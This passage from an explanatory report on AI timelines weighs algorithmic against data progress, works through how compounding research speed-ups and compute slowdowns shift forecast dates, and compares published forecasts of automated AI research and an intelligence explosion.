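Scale also affects which improvements researchers can discover. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a valuable change may look unimpressive in a small test, or even make a small model worse. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, summarises supporting research from the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

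But the Transformer's growing advantage was visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. A researcher who tested it at several small sizes, instead of just one, would have had good reason to try a larger one. This supports Davidson's reply that small experiments can guide large ones, at least for changes whose benefit grows smoothly with model size. Automated researchers could run many such comparisons and save the large tests for the best candidates.

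### Better algorithms or better data?

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress comes from better data. He writes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2, but performs far better because its data match the tasks people want models to do. Companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. They also build copies of popular websites where models can practise. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of about $1 billion.

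If experts have to cover every skill in this way, more automated researchers won't help much unless they can also supply the data. Millidge took the need for so much purpose-made data as a reason to expect longer timelines, because it suggests that models lack the core learning ability that a general intelligence would need. He admitted he had no detailed evidence and called his case "theoretically just vibes". As a direct test, he proposed training old and new model designs on both old and new data.

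Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei, later ran a version of that test. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text datasets from the same years. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of only about 15, rather than the 44 that multiplying them would give, so the gains overlapped.

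This result supports Millidge without contradicting Gundlach's team. Patel and Han tested only Transformer designs, so their experiment left out the largest architectural change, and both studies found only modest savings from later improvements to the design. Patel and Han also used small models and ten fairly easy tests. Small models probably benefit more from carefully chosen text, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Many design improvements may also have mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs stable, which a small experiment can't show.

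Most of the datasets in the study were selected from the same collection of web pages. Better selection from a fixed collection can improve models only up to a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost. Automated researchers could get the full boost sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that many past improvements in data are the kind an AI could find by training small models on different selections and comparing the results.

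Data for later training may be easier to expand. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design new environments for reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek's agent already has. This weakens Millidge's argument for long timelines more in programming and mathematics than in work such as running a clinical trial or managing a building project. Results in that kind of work take months or years, and training data can't accumulate faster than people do the work and record what happened.

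## How much could timelines shorten?

If AI progress ran at twice today's pace, a milestone six years away would arrive in three. Faster research alone may not double the pace, because growth in compute could slow at the same time. If compute stopped growing, methods would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast just to maintain today's pace. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to about 2050, partly because forecasters disagree about how much AI's help will compound and partly because they are predicting different events.

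### From speed to dates

If the pace doubles once and stays there, every wait is cut in half. If the pace itself doubles every year, N years of progress at today's pace take

log₂(1 + 0.69 × N)

years, where 0.69 is ln 2. Six years of progress then take 2.4 years.

| Progress needed, in years at today's pace | Pace doubles now and stays there | Pace doubles every two years | Pace doubles every year |
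|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.9 |

Compounding shortens the timelines to distant milestones the most. Suppose one person expects expert-level AI in two years and another expects it in 20, both assuming a constant pace. If the pace instead doubles every year, their corrected dates are less than three years apart.

Forecasters who relied on the trend before October 2025 could reasonably divide the remaining wait by 1.9, METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. But a forecast that extrapolates METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, already includes the faster pace, so dividing it by 1.9 would count the same speed-up twice.

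METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) points out that errors in the growth rate affect forecasts more than errors in the starting point. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of a working month. At the paper's doubling time of 218 days, models would reach a working month 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would reach it in spring 2027. If o1's true horizon had been only half as long, models would need one more doubling.

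### Compute and better methods together

Suppose that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's estimates, and that algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 13.5-fold a year. With log-linear returns, each input's contribution to the pace is the logarithm of its yearly growth:

ln 13.5 = ln 4.5 + ln 3, or 2.60 = 1.50 + 1.10.

If AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, efficiency rises ninefold a year instead of threefold. In natural-log units, the annual growth rate from algorithms rises from 1.10 to 2.20, and the combined rate from algorithms and compute rises from 2.60 to 3.70, a 42% increase. If compute stops growing, algorithmic progress must be 2.4 times as fast (2.60/1.10) to maintain the original combined rate.

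This table shows how many years it would take to make six years of progress at today's pace.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Methods improve as now | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 2.6 times | 7.6 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 times | 10.4 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| None | 14.2 | 7.1 | 3.6 |

If growth in compute fell to 1.5-fold a year while methods improved twice as fast, the milestone would still be six years away. The feedback claim and the scaling-limit claim would both be true, but neither effect would be visible in a chart of AI progress because they would cancel out.

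How much faster methods would have to improve to make up for a halt in compute growth depends on how fast they improve today. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining error fell by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, methods would have to improve 2.6 times as fast as they do now. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, the highest published estimate, improving 1.7 times as fast would be enough.

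The calculation also assumes that a threefold gain in efficiency is worth as much as three times the compute at any scale, and that methods keep improving even when compute doesn't grow. Neither assumption is certain. If efficiency at a fixed scale rises only 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach's team found for small models, a halt in compute growth would cut progress to 16% of today's pace, and methods would have to improve 6.4 times as fast to restore it. A halt would also limit experiments, so the bottom row of the table is optimistic.

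### If compute slows and nothing else can replace it

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out the case in which research depends entirely on compute. They use Jones's equation for research but replace labour with experimental compute, so extra researchers, human or artificial, add nothing. In the long run, methods then improve in proportion to growth in experimental compute, and

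growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute.

γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same methods, and the ratio λ/β is the return to research. The researchers estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for the return at OpenAI. With those values, ten times the training compute alone makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. If experimental compute also increases tenfold, methods eventually improve and the horizon becomes 7.7 times as long. If compute grows at half its former rate, so does the logarithm of the horizon, so the horizon takes twice as long to double.

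To test the formula, the researchers compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ greatly in training compute but share nearly the same methods. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's size suited its training data. The researchers don't consider the test decisive. They inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

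The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its computing costs, as reported by The Information. In that projection, compute grows at close to its usual rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

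Adding human researchers to the model barely changes the result, since halving the growth of compute still slows the growth of the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%. The flattening at the top of the line matters much more. If it is real, and each further increase in compute adds less to the horizon, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven.

That one-week milestone seems to have been reached already. METR's November results reportedly put the best models' time horizon at about a working week, and two more doublings at 3.6 months each would bring it to a month by mid-2027. The assumed slowdown would start after that, so it couldn't delay the one-month milestone. Limited compute could still delay longer horizons, and reliability at any length. But the forecast isn't evidence against the feedback claim, because its central assumption rules out a self-sustaining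 loop.

### If AI does all the research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers nearly the opposite case, in which AI has taken over all AI research and no other shortage slows progress. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the return to research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI, and calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. At that pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

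Most of the acceleration would come near the end. If the return to research stays constant, the pace t years after full automation is

1 / (1 − t/T)

times the starting pace. T is about 1.67 years if the pace reaches tenfold after 1.5 years. After nine months, progress would still be less than twice as fast. Over the full year and a half, AI would make about 3.8 years of progress, which puts it 2.3 years ahead of schedule. The next few months would matter far more, provided that the acceleration continued.

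The hardest assumption to defend is that no other shortage will slow progress. Ho and Whitfill's own adjustment for the cost of experiments would cut the return to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for the acceleration to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and point out that training runs can take three months or more. At ten times today's pace, a three-month run would span what is now 2.5 years of progress. Developers could improve an existing model through post-training instead of starting a new one, but nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

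Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated the same stage with a range for each uncertain input. Their three main inputs are:

- how much faster software improves when AI first takes over all the research, from 2 to 32 times;
- the return to research, from 0.4 to 3.6;
- how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, from 6 to 16 years' worth of recent progress.

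They estimate a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that more than ten years would. These estimates cover what happens after full automation, so they don't help predict when it will arrive.

A simplified calculation shows why the first two inputs matter. Suppose that compute is flat and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do. Further improvements also get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1 − 1/r), where r is the return to research. Three years of progress at today's pace multiplies effective compute by about 2,460. The table shows how long the same gain would take if it all had to come from software.

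| Initial speed-up | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 29 years | 3.6 years | 2 years |
| 8 times | 7.3 years | 11 months | 6 months |
| 32 times | 1.8 years | 3 months | 6 weeks |

If the return is 1, an eightfold initial speed-up is just enough to fit three years of progress into one, but even a 32-fold speed-up isn't enough if the return is 0.7.

The limit on software improvement matters most for the largest accelerations. If only six years' worth of improvement is left, software alone can't produce ten years' worth. In a discussion of the work, one of the two researchers said the range for this limit came largely from asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. He agreed with a critic that the range should be much wider, which would make a very dramatic explosion more likely.

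Passing the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't guarantee quick results either. In the earlier example with constant outside inputs, efficiency's growth rate takes 2.3 years to double if the elasticity is 1.2 and about 45 years if it is 1.01. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the effect on output in the wider economy may likewise take many decades to appear if the feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth.

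### Why the forecasts disagree

Forecasters often give dates for different events. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without people. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that point while its engineers were still doing valuable work.

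The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times what a person costs. Because the definition covers every such occupation, falling short in just one would delay the date.

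| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot, experts | 2025 | Pace of AI progress triples for two years before 2029 | 20% |
| METR pilot, superforecasters | 2025 | The same | 8% |
| Ord | February 2026 | Appreciable slowing of progress | from 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | median 2050 |
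| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | median 2047 |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its successor alone | at least 60% by end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI automates months-long AI research projects | mid-2028, tentatively |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |

(Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.)

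The table omits OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) also mentions, because it is a goal and not a forecast. The term "intelligence explosion" has no agreed meaning. Chan and colleagues use it for years of progress compressed into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that would become infinite in finite time.

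The AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its AI 2027 model had, largely because it assumed a smaller early speedup. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update, whose title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

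METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought the supply of physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much. If effective compute had been growing 13.5-fold a year and training compute kept growing 4.5-fold, methods would have to improve 5.7 times as fast as before to triple the growth rate of effective compute.

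METR then asked how the answers would change if AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, but the experts' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. The experts put the chance of a tripling above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. These medians are fragile because so few people took part and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

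These estimates also look low given the measurements of 2026. Epoch AI's index rose about 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before. If METR's 1.9-fold estimate for Anthropic comes on top of that, the combined pace is 3.6 times the old one, which is above the survey's threshold. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, gives 2.7 times, which is below it. The comparison is rough because the index doesn't measure effective compute directly, and the faster pace would also have to last two years.

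The much later dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey partly reflect its definition of AGI. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, their median would probably be in the late 2050s.

The experts also expected slower progress on narrower tests. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, so the experts' date implies a doubling time of about 20 months, compared with seven months from 2019 to 2025. In May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, close to the 3.4 hours the experts had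 expected by the end of the year.

An expected slowdown in construction could explain some of this caution. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the capacity of the world's largest cloud data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. That is about 17% a year, far below the recent growth in power for AI, though these totals include data centres that do other work.

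Ord's expectation of slower progress from 2027 also depends on compute. If he is right about scaling, and growth in compute contributes half as much to progress as it does now, the total pace in the earlier calculation would fall by 29%. Methods would have to improve about 1.7 times as fast to make up for it. That speedup is within the range of METR's estimates for Anthropic, so overall progress might not slow even if Ord is right about scaling.

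Past accuracy doesn't yet favour either side. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did slightly worse on questions about 2025 than people who expected it later, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because they disagree about how much those scores will matter outside the tests.
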